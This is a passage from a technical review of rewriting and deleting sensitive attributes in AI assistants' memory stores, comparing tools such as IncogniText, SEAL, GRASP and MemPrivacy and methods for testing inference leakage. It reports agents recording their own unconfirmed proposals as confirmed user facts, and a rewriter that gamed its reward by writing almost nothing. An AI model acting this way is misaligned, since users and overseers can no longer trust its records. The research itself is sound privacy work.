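On the conversations, IncogniText protected privacy clearly better, but about two thirds of its texts contained something invented. On the posts disclosing a health condition, the loop with checking leaked slightly less than IncogniText without planting false cues, and the ranking was the same when GPT-4o inferred the attributes. IncogniText may lose its advantage on these posts because most of them state the condition outright, so deleting the statement is enough. False cues probably help most when the true ones are numerous and hard to find.

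Frikha and colleagues argue that invented details should not count against a text's utility, since the writer wants them there. That is reasonable for an anonymous post, which strangers read. But an assistant reads its stored memories to help the writer, so invented details could make its help worse.

### Reversing a false value

A low rate of correct guesses doesn't prove that the information is gone. IncogniText reduced correct inferences by at least 90% for every attribute except income, so the inferring model was right about sex at most 10% of the time, compared with about half the time for a coin toss. If the model always answers "male" or "female", anyone who knows that the writer used IncogniText can reverse its answer and be right about nine times out of ten. Duong and colleagues demonstrated the same problem by swapping every word that revealed a patient's sex for its opposite. A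 model could undo the swaps once it knew the rule.

The reply is that nobody can undo a randomly chosen value with a rule, as Duong and colleagues themselves point out. This is correct, but the value has to be random in the right way. Frikha and colleagues always chose a target other than the true value, and they acknowledge that someone who saw many rewritten texts by the same person could notice which value never came up. Suppose an attribute has ten possible values and the program draws a new wrong one for each text. The chance that a particular wrong value never appears in *n* texts is

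(8/9)^*n*

For 50 texts this is about 0.3%, so the true value is almost certainly the only one missing. Frikha and colleagues suggest drawing the target from all values, including the true one. The target then provides no evidence of the true value, but any true cues left in the text still provide some.

This is a form of randomized response, a survey technique that lets people answer a sensitive question and still plausibly deny the answer. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) gives the usual condition for how much an answer may reveal. For any answer *y* and any two true values *w* and *w*′,

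P(*y* | *w*) ≤ *e*^*ε* × P(*y* | *w*′)

An answer can multiply the odds of one value over another by at most *e*^*ε*. If everyone answers "do you have diabetes?" truthfully with a probability of 3/4 and gives the opposite answer otherwise, that limit is 3. A "yes" then raises the probability of diabetes from 1% to only about 3%.

A survey researcher can tolerate this because the false answers largely cancel out over thousands of people, but an assistant helps one person at a time. If it stored answers produced this way, a quarter of its users without diabetes would have diabetes recorded in their memories, and a user who deleted the condition would still find it there three times out of four. Drawing evenly from ten values is less harmful, but one deletion in ten would leave the true value in place, and the user would reasonably conclude that the deletion had failed.

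Drawing a new value for every record would also make the records contradict each other. The program would have to draw one false value and use it in every record, including future ones. This gives the user a consistent false identity, which makes the false value more convincing to both outsiders and the assistant.

### False facts in the user's own memory

Several studies of accidental memory errors suggest what an assistant would do with a false value. In one case from *ColaBench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, a user confirmed taking a prescription pain medicine and the system recorded it as an opioid. The assistant then gave advice about opioids as though it applied to this user. A false memory of a nut allergy would be mostly harmless, but a false medical condition chosen at random could lead to bad advice about drugs, diet or exercise.

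A missing fact is safer than a false one because the assistant can ask about it. If the store contains no health information and the user asks for advice on fasting, a careful assistant will ask whether any condition makes fasting risky. If the user takes insulin but the store lists a nut allergy as their only condition, the assistant has less reason to ask, even though fasting is dangerous for them.

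The assistant also couldn't easily tell that the value was false. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) tested two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, which sometimes saved their own proposals that the user had never responded to. They recorded between 86% and 100% of these saved proposals as confirmed information or facts about the user. A false value inserted by a rewriter would presumably look just as authoritative, and later summaries could repeat it.

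False memories could affect actions as well as advice. An agent with the false nut allergy in its memory might enter it on an airline booking. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that agents with access to personal memories made substantially more errors in the details they passed to outside programs than agents without access, even though the memories were true.

Correcting the assistant may not stop it from using a false record. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that recognized a user's new interest in Indian classical music and found suitable material, but still tied its answer to the user's old interest in Pacific Island texts and rhythms. Similarly, a user who says "I have no allergies" might keep getting nut-free suggestions until someone deletes the false record of a nut allergy.

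Contradictions can weaken the privacy benefit too. If the store lists a nut allergy but the user asked for a peanut sauce recipe in last week's chat, the request is evidence against the allergy, and a model could then infer another explanation for the fridge. Pilán and colleagues warn that false replacements may let an attacker identify the protected terms and concentrate on them.

The case for false values is stronger when the assistant never uses them. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) proposes a defence against outsiders who watch an AI research agent's internet traffic. Along with the real prompt, the agent sends decoy prompts written for an imaginary person whose traits conflict with the user's. The observer sees traffic from both, but the user receives only the answer to the real prompt.

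An assistant could similarly add decoy records to its store and ignore them when helping the user. But it would need a list of the decoys, and anyone who obtained both the list and the store could ignore them too. False values are easier to justify in a copy that the user gives to someone else, because the assistant doesn't rely on that copy. In a chat log donated to researchers, though, they could still distort the research.

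### When a gap is itself a cue

Deletion avoids these problems but may leave a visible gap. Pilán and colleagues note that blanks and generic labels show readers that a document is sensitive, which may attract attacks. A label such as "[HEALTH CONDITION]" also reveals what kind of fact is missing. For this reason, *RedacBench* (2026), a test of how well AI removes secrets from documents, prohibits placeholders and instructs its editing model to use general descriptions, so "John Doe" becomes "the employee".

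A gap reveals more when people with the deleted attribute are more likely than others to leave one. In an invented example, 30% of users with diabetes delete a health record at some point, compared with 3% of everyone else. A visible deletion of a health record then has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the probability of diabetes from 1% to about 9%. If the store shows only that the user deleted something, the ratio is probably close to 1, because people delete records for many reasons. A gap is also uninformative when a rule creates it for everyone. For example, Claude leaves health out of memory by default, so the absence of health records gives no information about a particular user.

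A deletion reveals the most when it leaves behind a record naming what was deleted. *Reglos* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that responds to a request to forget by marking the matching facts as expired and saving the request itself. The system then shows the model all such requests at the start of each conversation context, with an instruction never to rely on what they mention. The researchers added this after an earlier version treated "please forget that I take sertraline" as something to remember.

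The saved requests improve the assistant's behaviour. The earlier version failed all nine forgetting questions the researchers used during development, and the new one answered eight correctly. On the forgetting questions in a larger benchmark, the finished system scored 78.1%, compared with 61.3% for the best of three competing systems. But the store now contains a sentence saying that the user takes sertraline, an antidepressant, and wants to hide it, so anyone with a copy of the store can read this without having to infer it.

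An assistant can avoid this by not saving the request, as DeLLM does, or by saving only a broad category such as "health". The broad category is less revealing but gives the model less information, and an assistant that refuses every question about health could reveal that something is missing. Deleting a whole saved memory leaves no visible gap if the entries aren't numbered. Deleting a user's message from a chat log also requires deleting the assistant's reply, because a reply without a question shows that the user removed something and often what it was about.

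## Rewriting by users and by small models on their own devices

Most of the strongest rewriters run on a company's servers, so the company receives the original text. Whether this matters depends on whom the user wants to hide the attribute from and who already has the text.

### Who may see the original text

An assistant's provider already holds the user's memories and chat logs, so if the user with diabetes asks ChatGPT to forget the condition and OpenAI has one of its own models rewrite R1 to R4, OpenAI learns nothing it couldn't have worked out before. The rewriting still keeps the assistant from bringing up diabetes later, and it protects against anyone who obtains a copy of the store afterwards. But the provider also has to delete the original records and the rewriter's working notes. In the loop of inferring and editing, those notes contain a guess such as "type 1 diabetes" and a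 list of the records that support it.

Using a hosted rewriter reveals the original text to the company that runs it, which is a problem if the company doesn't already have that text. The user may not have sent the message yet, may keep the memory store on their own computer, or may want one company's model to clean up a log from another's. In these cases, the user can edit by hand or run a small model locally. But neither option hides what the assistant needs for the current task. Someone who wants carbohydrate counts has to ask for them, and the provider receives that request even if the user has carefully edited the older records.

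### How well people edit by hand

*Beyond PII* tested whether people can recognize and remove cues themselves. In June and July 2025, 240 US adults each worked on four invented comments from SynthPAI, drawn from a set of 32. Each comment revealed one of the usual eight attributes, with four comments per attribute. For each comment, participants rated how likely a model was to infer each of the eight attributes, learned which one it could infer, and then tried to rewrite the comment to prevent that inference.

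Participants recognized the revealed attribute 48% of the time. Random answers would have scored 40%, because two of the five possible ratings counted as a yes. Participants did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. Only 8% recognized the attribute in all four comments. Another 14% missed it every time, about as many as random answers would produce. Frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

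These were strangers' comments, and people may be better judges of their own records. The user with diabetes knows why they want a hotel fridge, so R1 would probably stand out to them. They would still have to find it among thousands of messages, and few people know which of their phrases reveal their age.

The researchers compared the participants' rewrites with those of ChatGPT and Rescriber (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a browser extension that highlights personal information in a ChatGPT message before the user sends it. The user can replace each item with a placeholder such as "[NAME1]" or have a model word it more generally. If ChatGPT's reply contains a placeholder, the extension puts the original words back.

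| Rewriter | Rewrites that prevented the inference |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% |
| Participants | 27.6% |
| Rescriber, placeholders | 24% |
| Rescriber, broader terms | 12% |

Rescriber's percentages cover only the 78% of comments in which it found anything to change. If the other comments count as failures, its rates fall to about 19% and 9%, or about six and three of the study's 32 comments. With so few successes, the small gap between Rescriber and the participants is weak evidence of a real difference. ChatGPT's lead over the participants is clearer, although it had only one simple prompt and one attempt per comment.

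People mostly failed because they changed the wording but left the cue to the attribute in place. Of the 124 rewrites the researchers examined closely, 60% used paraphrase. Paraphrase prevented the inference 37% of the time, less often than any other kind of edit. One taxi driver's comment mentioned "driving them around". A participant changed this to giving people rides, which still pointed to the job, while ChatGPT removed the mention of driving.

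Sometimes a participant did better. One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of the Munich Residenz. ChatGPT changed the building to "a famous palace", but the monarch and the halls still revealed the city. A participant wrote about a local ghost story and an executed man, and the model could no longer infer Munich. But overall, the participants' rewrites, whether or not they prevented the inference, were less similar to the originals than either program's.

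Rescriber's poor result isn't surprising, because Zhou and colleagues built it to limit what users tell a provider and explicitly excluded the inference of unstated attributes. Their study is more useful for comparing a small model, Llama 3 8B running on the user's own computer, with a large one, GPT-4o. About 94% of the items that each version flagged were correct. But the local version found only 63% of the personal information in 240 test messages, while the GPT-4o version found 88%. Twelve people who tried both liked them about equally, which suggests that users may not notice what a small model misses.

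### Training a small model to rewrite

A small model can learn to rewrite from a large one. Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025), in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, call their method SEAL. It trains the small model as follows:

1. GPT-4o runs the loop of inferring and editing on invented comments from 275 SynthPAI profiles, for up to three rounds. It saves every version, along with the attributes it could still infer, its certainty, and ratings of the text's utility.
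2. A program picks pairs of versions in which the later one is more private and at least as useful. A version is more private if GPT-4o correctly infers fewer attributes from it, or the same number with less certainty.
3. The small model practises three tasks on these data: turning the earlier version of a pair into the later one, inferring attributes from a text, and rating a rewrite.
4. The small model then sees a text with two possible rewrites, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. This step is called direct preference optimization (DPO).

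If *p* is the privacy score and *u* the utility score, version *j* can serve as a model answer for an earlier version *i* when

*p*(*j*) > *p*(*i*) and *u*(*j*) ≥ *u*(*i*)

This rule is strict. One comment in the training data begins "Schools today champion skill", and GPT-4o guessed from it that the writer was a teacher. Changing "schools" to "institutions" didn't prevent the guess, but changing it to "organizations" did. The rating for meaning fell from 10 to 9 with the first edit and to 8 with the second. No pair from this sequence meets the rule, because the only version that hides the occupation also has the lowest rating for meaning. The sequence can still be used to teach the small model to infer and to judge.

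Once trained, the small model rewrites the text, infers attributes from its own rewrite, and edits again without using another model. During training, GPT-4o processes only invented comments, so the user's real text never has to leave the device.

Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on comments from 25 profiles that it hadn't seen in training. One round of editing lowered inference accuracy from 62.5% to 39.1%, compared with 43.4% when GPT-4o did the editing. On the harder set of 500 texts that reveal attributes through context, the small model did slightly worse than GPT-4o, lowering accuracy from 84.6% to 60.9%, compared with 56.8% for GPT-4o. Two more rounds with the small model lowered accuracy to 26.3% on the first set and 50.5% on the harder one. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters stopped improving after fewer rounds than the 8-billion-parameter models. Those with about 1 billion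 were weaker still, though better than Azure's removal of names and places.

The extra rounds removed a lot of meaning. On the first set, the score for meaning fell from 0.83 after one round to 0.67 after three. One writer in Tokyo wrote that "even vending machines are built into apartment walls here". After five rounds, the small model had turned this into a statement that things can sometimes be found in unexpected places. GPT-4o's fifth version still mentioned vending machines built into structures.

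### Learning from its own rewrites

SEAL's preference step only teaches the small model to choose among rewrites that GPT-4o has already produced. In GRASP, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh replace this step with reinforcement learning, in which the small model tries new rewrites and a program scores them. They start with Llama 3.1 8B and train it on the same three tasks as SEAL. One copy then stays fixed as the inferring model and judge, while another learns to edit.

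For each of 5,000 training texts, the learning copy writes eight versions. Suppose a text has *N* attributes to hide, and the fixed copy still makes a confident guess about *n* of them, with an average confidence of *c* between 0 and 1. The privacy score *P* and the total reward *R* are

*P* = 0.7 × (1 − *n*/*N*) + 0.3 × (1 − *c*)

*R* = 0.9 × *P* + 0.1 × *U*

where *U* is the fixed copy's rating of utility. If nothing can be guessed, *P* is 1. A version with a utility below 0.55, or with less than half or more than twice as many words as the original, gets −1 instead. Without the length limits, the model learned to write almost nothing, which leaks nothing.

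The program then compares the eight rewards with their average. Training makes the wording of versions that scored above the average more likely and the wording of those below it less likely, in small steps that keep the model close to its starting point. This procedure is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

The reward strongly favours privacy over utility. A version that leaves one of four attributes guessable with a confidence of 0.8 and has a utility of 0.9 would get a reward of about 0.62. A version that hides all four but has a utility of only 0.6 would get 0.96. As long as utility stays above the minimum, lowering it by 0.3 reduces the reward by just 0.03.

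Without the confidence term, editing had almost no effect. GLM-5 could infer 78.1% of the attributes in the harder set before any editing and 77.3% after three rounds. Most of the eight versions probably received the same score, which gave the model being trained nothing to learn from.

GRASP also penalizes a rewrite for a confident guess, even a wrong one. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh argue that otherwise the model would learn to disguise cues just well enough to mislead the fixed copy, and a stronger model would still infer the attributes. The argument is plausible, but their experiment supports it only weakly. After three rounds on the harder set, GLM-5 inferred 37.7% of the attributes with the normal reward and 39.5% when the reward penalized only correct guesses.

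The next table compares the finished rewriters on the harder set. GLM-5 inferred the attributes and rated the texts. Utility is the average of the scores for meaning, readability and the absence of invented information. The table shows SEAL and GRASP at the round with the best balance of privacy and utility, and also shows GRASP at its most private round.

| Editor | Attributes inferred (%) | Meaning | Utility |
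|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.5 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.4 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| SEAL | 42.0 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| GRASP, best balance | 37.9 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| GRASP, most private | 33.2 | 0.36 | 0.71 |

GRASP hides more than the hosted models, but it also removes much more of the meaning. Gemini (0.301) and Claude (0.299) score slightly higher than GRASP (0.294) on a combined measure that subtracts the relative loss of utility from the relative gain in privacy.

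Comparing rounds with about the same utility is fairer. At a utility of 0.90 to 0.91 on the harder set, GLM-5 inferred 47.8% of the attributes after editing by Gemini, 50.8% after Claude and 51.9% after GRASP. On the easier comments, GRASP did better at similar utility, with 32–38% of attributes inferred in two sets of results, against about 40% for the hosted models. A small local model, with 8 billion parameters and dating from 2024, can therefore roughly match these hosted editors, but its lower leakage on the harder set comes largely from heavier editing.

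Heavier editing removes more of the cues to education and age, which the hosted models barely reduced. In GRASP's most private round, GLM-5 inferred education in 41.7% of cases and age in 53.4%, compared with more than 65% for both with every hosted editor. The rate for location hardly differed, because the hosted models had already removed most location cues.

Text rewritten this way might be useless to an assistant. In one comment, the writer says that rent takes up most of their paycheck. GRASP changes this to say that paying for a place to live can be expensive, which hides the low income and reads naturally. But the new version is a general observation about housing, with no information about the user that an assistant could use to help with a budget.

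The researchers estimate that running the loop locally costs about 1% as much as using GPT-4o. But each round of editing and inferring took 13.8 seconds per comment on one graphics processor, compared with 3.4 to 5.6 seconds for the hosted models. At that speed, one round on the 2,893 messages of an average MemCut conversation would take about 11 hours if the program handled them one at a time. Processing several messages at once would shorten this, but a phone would be slower than the hardware in the test.

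SEAL and GRASP learned only the standard eight attributes, and only from single comments, which is a more serious obstacle for the user with diabetes. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh state that covering health would require new training data and retraining. Even after retraining, a model that reads one record at a time might flag none of R1 to R4.

### Memory divided between the device and the cloud

Another approach keeps the private facts on the user's device and leaves the rest of the memory in the cloud. For *MemPrivacy*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to find private facts in a message before it leaves the device. The system replaces each fact with a numbered placeholder that names the fact's type, such as EMAIL_1, and keeps the original value in a local database. The cloud assistant stores and searches only the version with placeholders.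 When it replies, the device fills in the real values, so the user sees a normal answer.

The system sorts information into four levels. The highest contains passwords and other secrets that give immediate access. The next contains sensitive facts such as diagnoses and bank details, and the third contains identifying facts such as names, ages and employers. Users can choose which of these three levels to hide. The lowest level covers preferences and habits, and the instructions tell the model not to extract them. One example in the instructions is a person who runs at six every morning.

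Typed placeholders lowered the assistant's accuracy by at most 1.6 points across three memory programs and two sets of questions. With the memory program Mem0, the assistant answered 68.6% of questions correctly when it stored the original text and 67.9% when typed placeholders hid all three levels. Accuracy fell to 63.9% with placeholders that didn't name a type, and to 26.8% with asterisks, which the device couldn't turn back into the original values.

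Chen and colleagues measured privacy by how well the small models find stated facts. The best model reached an F1 of 86% on their own test conversations and 94% on a second dataset, outperforming much larger general models. Their formal definition of leakage includes attacks that infer private facts from the protected text, but they report no such attack. The results therefore show protection against exposing stated facts, but not whether the protected text still allows inference from cues.

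Many cues belong to the lowest level. The system would replace "type 1 diabetes" with a placeholder for a medical fact, and it might do the same for the medicine in R1 or the eye specialist in R4. The juice on long runs and the carbohydrate counts look like habits and preferences, so they would go to the cloud unchanged. The paper's policy table describes this level as potentially "linkable or inferable" but still permits it in long-term memory. Another rule forbids keeping combinations of interests that could support sensitive inferences, but the researchers don't test any way of finding such combinations.

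A typed placeholder can help a model infer the fact it replaces. It shows what kind of fact is missing, and because the system uses the same placeholder in every session, it also links all the records that mention the condition. A cloud model would then only have to work out which condition fits the juice and the carbohydrate counts.

Dividing the data between the device and the cloud has one advantage for deletion. If the device erases its copy of "type 1 diabetes", the matching placeholders in the cloud immediately lose the value they stood for, including those in summaries and old backups. However, the provider could still read the habits stored beside them and infer the condition.

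## Testing a rewritten record against strong inferring models

A count of the stated facts an editor finds, like the one for MemPrivacy, does not measure what a model can still infer from the edited text. To measure that, a tester has to give the text to a model and ask it to infer the deleted attributes. The result depends on the model, the question and what counts as a success, and a careless test can make a bad edit look private.

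### Why counting removed words is misleading

*Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scored the same edited texts both ways. Its benchmark contains 144 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights and 531 invented online posts. It lists the 1,712 people mentioned in these documents and 7,040 facts about them in 15 categories such as age, occupation and nationality. The researchers ran several editors on the rulings and on 151 of the posts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then listed the people in each edited text and tried to infer the facts about each person.

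A correct inference counts as 1, and a less precise one, such as California for Los Angeles, counts as ½. Suppose a document mentions three people with 4, 2 and 3 facts, and the model scores 2, 1.5 and 0 on them. Taking all nine facts together, the editor has protected

1 − (2 + 1.5 + 0) / 9 = 61%

The three people's protection rates are 50%, 25% and 100%, which average 58%. The average over people is more sensitive to someone like the second person, who has few facts but is badly exposed.

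The table gives results for the rulings. The first editor, the tagger, is a small trained model that replaces names, places and similar items with labels. The second is GPT-4.1 instructed to remove listed types of information. The third is the loop of inferring and editing, also run with GPT-4.1.

| Editor | Direct identifiers fully masked (%) | Facts protected, applicant only (%) | Facts protected, everyone (%) |
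|---|---|---|---|
| Tagger | 99.7 | 38.4 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4.1, one instruction | 100 | 63.8 | 67.4 |
| Loop | 100 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

Claude could still infer about two thirds of the facts after two of the three editors had rewritten the record, even though all three are nearly perfect by the usual count. Some of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since sex is one of the categories. Oh and colleagues didn't subtract a baseline for guessing, so the protection rates are somewhat too low. But lucky guesses can't explain the large differences between the editors.

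The loop protected the applicant better than everyone else because the researchers had told it to protect only the applicant. It did far better on the posts than on the rulings, protecting 87% of all facts in the posts. The posts average 260 characters and the rulings 3,918, so a ruling gives a model much more context to draw on, and an assistant's store is longer than either.

Counting also gives every removed item the same weight. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) object that an editor can score well by removing a person's gender, which half the population shares, while missing a date of birth. They generated texts from US census records, ran 12 editing tools on them and had a model infer personal details from the edited texts. They then calculated whether those details would narrow the US population to fewer than five people. The average risk was 44% when identifiers appeared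 in standard form and 69% when they appeared in unusual forms. The loop lowered the risk drastically when given the exact list of attributes in the text, but worked less well with a generic list.

These risks concern identifying a person, but the objection applies equally to inferring a deleted attribute. Counting removed cues gives the same weight to a cue that makes it eight times more likely that the user has diabetes as to one that barely changes the odds, even though removing the first matters much more.

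### What a test has to fix

Six choices determine what a test of inference measures. For the user with diabetes, they might be as follows:

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Text shown | R1 to R5 after rewriting, with their dates |
| Person and attribute | the account holder's health condition |
| Answer options | type 1 diabetes, a food allergy, migraine, none |
| Baseline guess | the same question with no text |
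| Inferring model | a model that took no part in the rewriting |
| Refusals | count as a wrong answer, or leave out |

The order of the answer options can distort the baseline guess. In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, Duong and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for a person's sex without showing it any text, and it mostly chose whichever option came first. When the true value came first in four of eight trials, the model gave it an average probability of 0.50, but when it came first in seven, the average was 0.87. A tester who doesn't balance the order could mistake this order effect for leakage or for protection.

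Leaving out the answer options can make even a revealing text look fairly private, because a cautious model may answer "unknown" instead of guessing. The researchers also asked GPT-4o-mini to name the attribute in one word or answer "unknown". On medical exam questions that still contained plenty of cues, it named a value only 27% of the time and was right 21% of the time. After editing, it was right about 6% of the time.

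### A score that rewards misleading the model

Duong and colleagues express leakage as the share of the distance from the baseline guess to certainty that the text provides. If π is the probability the model gives the true value without the text and *p* the probability it gives with the text, the clipped leakage score is

*d* = clip((*p* − π) / (1 − π), 0, 1)

"Clip" means anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. In the earlier odds example, the baseline probability of diabetes was 1%, and the probability after deleting one of three cues was 39%. The score is (0.39 − 0.01) / 0.99 = 0.38.

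When *p* falls below π, clipping gives misleading text the same score as text that reveals nothing about the attribute. Suppose the attribute is a user's sex, with a baseline of 0.5. If *p* is 0.5 after the edit, the score is 0. If the edited text makes the model almost certain that a woman is a man, *p* might be 0.05. The formula then gives −0.9, which is clipped to 0. This second edit has the same weakness as IncogniText, because others can reverse the wrong answer.

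To find out how much this matters, the researchers built a deliberately bad editor, SWAP. They took 1,249 medical exam questions, the same 144 court rulings and 281 invented Reddit posts, and first ran a program that replaced names and similar items with labels. Their own editor, SACC, then used fixed word lists and a grammar parser to find the remaining words that reveal sex, occupation or relationship status. SACC replaces each of these with a neutral word, such as "they" for "he", or with a blank if it has no neutral word. A second version always uses blanks. SWAP starts from this second version and fills each blank for sex with the opposite word, so "she" becomes "he" and "wife" becomes "husband".

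The next table shows GPT-4o-mini's guesses about whether 1,473 patients and other people in the exam questions were male. A guess counts as near the baseline if its probability is within 5 percentage points of the baseline. The last column, the AUC, shows how often the model gives a man a higher probability of being male than it gives a woman. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Version | Closer to the truth (%) | Near the baseline (%) | Further from the truth (%) | Pairs ranked correctly (%) |
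|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 85.1 | 0.9 | 14.0 | 88.8 |
| Blanks | 62.6 | 10.3 | 27.2 | 73.9 |
| Neutral words | 57.7 | 18.2 | 24.1 | 71.9 |
| SWAP | 25.2 | 2.0 | 72.8 | 18.0 |

SWAP ranked as the most private of eight versions by average leakage score for sex (0.24, compared with 0.50 for the blanks) and by plain accuracy, but sixth by distance from 50%. Distance from 50% matters because if a model ranks only 18% of pairs correctly, reversing its answers would get 82% right, which is more reliable than inferring sex from the version with blanks.

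The researchers then told GPT-4o-mini how SWAP works and asked again about 1,513 people. The mean probability of the true value rose from 0.252 to 0.769, and the model now rated the true sex as more likely for 80% of them. The text hadn't changed, so it already contained the information.

Telling the inferring model how a record was rewritten doesn't always help it recover the deleted attribute. When the researchers described the ordinary editors to the model, the probability it gave the true sex fell, and the leakage score for neutral words dropped from 0.43 to 0.34. "They" could have replaced either "he" or "she", so knowing the rule doesn't reveal the original word. A test should still include this step, because a low score from a model that doesn't know the rule could mean that the attribute was only disguised.

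The table also shows the limits of word lists. Even with neutral words, the model moved closer to the truth for more than half the people. The researchers found that only 4% of the texts behind these cases still contained a word from SACC's lists. About a third mentioned something like pregnancy or menstruation, which a list of pronouns and family words doesn't cover.

### How often the verdict depends on the test

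Duong and colleagues next asked how far the conclusions about ordinary edits depend on the test. For each pair of versions, they recorded which one leaked less, or that the data couldn't separate them. Then they changed the test one choice at a time.

Changing the inferring model had the largest effect. When the researchers used GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 30B, 124 of 504 verdicts changed, about a quarter. Only 5 of these were reversals. In the other 119, a clear difference became too uncertain to count or an uncertain one became clear. Changing the order of the answer options altered about 5% of verdicts, not much more than the 1–4% that changed when the researchers only repeated their random resampling of the documents.

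One reversal affects a practical choice, whether to use neutral words or blanks. In the court rulings, neutral words leaked less than blanks with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen, by 0.022 and 0.042 on the leakage score, but 0.023 more with Llama. These differences are small, and most tests with a single model would probably identify the better of two clearly different editors. Still, reversals in a quarter of the verdicts are a lot for anyone claiming that an edit has a definite effect.

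A test can also measure inferences about the wrong person. In the rulings with labels only, GPT-4o-mini ranked 98% of pairs correctly for the first person named in each ruling, but only 32% for the others, because it tended to assign them the first person's sex. The pooled figure of 53% looks like excellent protection but is misleading for both groups. The same problem arises when users ask an assistant for help on behalf of relatives. If the store contains recipes for a user's mother, who has diabetes, the model may infer that the user has diabetes. If the test question refers only to "the person in the text", the evaluator can't tell which of them the answer is about.

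Refusals changed the results most in a test with GPT-4.1-mini, which reasoned briefly before answering. It declined to answer for 2% of the people in the exam questions with labels only, but for about a fifth after SACC had edited them. Editing lowered the leakage score by 0.095 when the researchers left refusals out, and by 0.250 when they counted each refusal as no information.

Some refusals come from missing evidence and others from a model's reluctance to discuss personal information, and the second kind offers little protection. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) invented 822 interviews based on public information about real people, then had AI agents with web search try to name those people. Telling the agents to respect privacy lowered the success rate from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the agent had found it during the search. Yan and colleagues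 report that the string they add to make models decline also works on models they hadn't tuned it for, but anyone with a copy of the store can remove it.

### Weaker and stronger inferring models

Testing with a weak inferring model can miss both the leakage and the benefit of editing. In the court rulings, SACC lowered the leakage score for sex by 0.25 when GPT-4o-mini made the inferences and by 0.21 with Qwen3 30B. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the reduction was only 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. Llama had inferred less from the unedited rulings, so there was less leakage for editing to remove. A tester who used only Llama might have concluded that the editing was useless, or that the unedited rulings were fairly safe.

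The differences are smaller among more capable models. Duan and colleagues gave the texts that Llama 3 8B had rewritten to both DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-4o.

| Texts and method | Correct, DeepSeek (%) | Correct, GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, original loop | 19.5 | 19.9 |
| Conversations, loop with checking | 21.3 | 22.4 |
| Conversations, IncogniText | 12.3 | 14.1 |
| Health posts, original loop | 15.9 | 12.5 |
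| Health posts, loop with checking | 11.4 | 9.8 |
| Health posts, IncogniText | 12.8 | 10.9 |

GPT-4o inferred slightly more from the conversations and DeepSeek more from the health posts, so neither was the stronger attacker on both. Oh and colleagues also repeated their test with GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The editors ranked almost identically under all three models, with rank correlations of at least 0.98, and the better editors' protection rates differed by 1.3 to 4.6 points across models.

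One good model may therefore be enough to choose between editors, but not to show that a particular user is safe, because two models with the same average can succeed on different people. If five models each infer the attribute of 10% of users, someone with a copy of a store can try all five, and the share of users exposed to at least one could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Wen and Li tested agents that identified people from interviews with the help of public web pages. They replaced names, places and similar items in a sample of interviews that the agents had been able to identify, and at least one agent still succeeded on 85.3% of them. Inferring a health condition is a different task, but there too, several attackers together should succeed on more people than one does alone.

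When several models are tested, most of their answers may be wrong, but the models' own confidence helps a great deal in identifying the correct ones. For six of the agents with web search, 18–45% of all the names they proposed were correct, compared with 89–97% of the names they marked as high-confidence. An average accuracy of 20% could therefore reflect weak guesses about every user or near-certainty about a fifth of them, which is much worse for that fifth.

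Stronger reasoning may also make false cues less effective. When Wen and Li replaced identifying details with plausible false ones, the agents' average accuracy halved, but several reasoning models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and continued. A model could treat the false nut allergy the same way.

### Why passing the rewriter's own test proves little

If the loop's inferring model misses a cue, it also misses that cue when it scores the result, as the tests of GPT-4 and IncogniText showed.

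In an invented example, 30 of 100 texts still contain a revealing cue after the first edit. The inferring model detects 24 of these cues, and a second edit removes them. Six texts still leak, but the same model finds nothing in any of the 100. A different model that detects 80% of such cues, and doesn't tend to miss the same ones as the first, would find about five. It would find fewer if it did tend to miss the same ones, so a second model from the same developer, which is likely to do so, is a poor check.

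Future models may also read any record that stays in the store. The likelihood ratio of its wording is fixed, at least while the world it describes stays the same, but models differ in how much of the evidence they use. Suppose ten reworded records each make diabetes 1.5 times more likely and the cues are independent. A model that ignores these hints would estimate the probability at the 1% baseline, while a later model that uses all ten would multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and estimate 37%. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee protection against future models with much stronger reasoning, or against attackers who already know a lot about the person.

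The assistant's provider can repeat the test whenever it changes models and rewrite the store again if necessary, but it can't rewrite a copy someone has already taken.

### A test for one deleted attribute

None of these studies tests all of this together on an assistant's store. The following design is a synthesis of their methods and not an established protocol. It would test a rewriter on volunteers or invented users before anyone relies on it:

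1. **Choose three kinds of user.** The first has diabetes, disclosed it and later asked the assistant to forget it. The second is a copy of the first with a neutral message in place of the disclosure. The third doesn't have diabetes but is similar in age, occupation and how much they use the assistant.
2. **Treat all three stores alike.** Each goes through the same deletion request for "health condition" and the same rewriter. Otherwise the signs of editing would reveal who had something to hide.
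3. **Show the whole store.** This includes chats, memories, summaries, pictures, dates and any visible gaps.
4. **Ask several strong models.** They should come from different developers, and the rewriter should have used none of them. Each gives a probability for every option, with the order balanced, and also answers an open question.
5. **Explain the editing rule and ask again.** The models learn how the rewriter works but not what it changed for this user.
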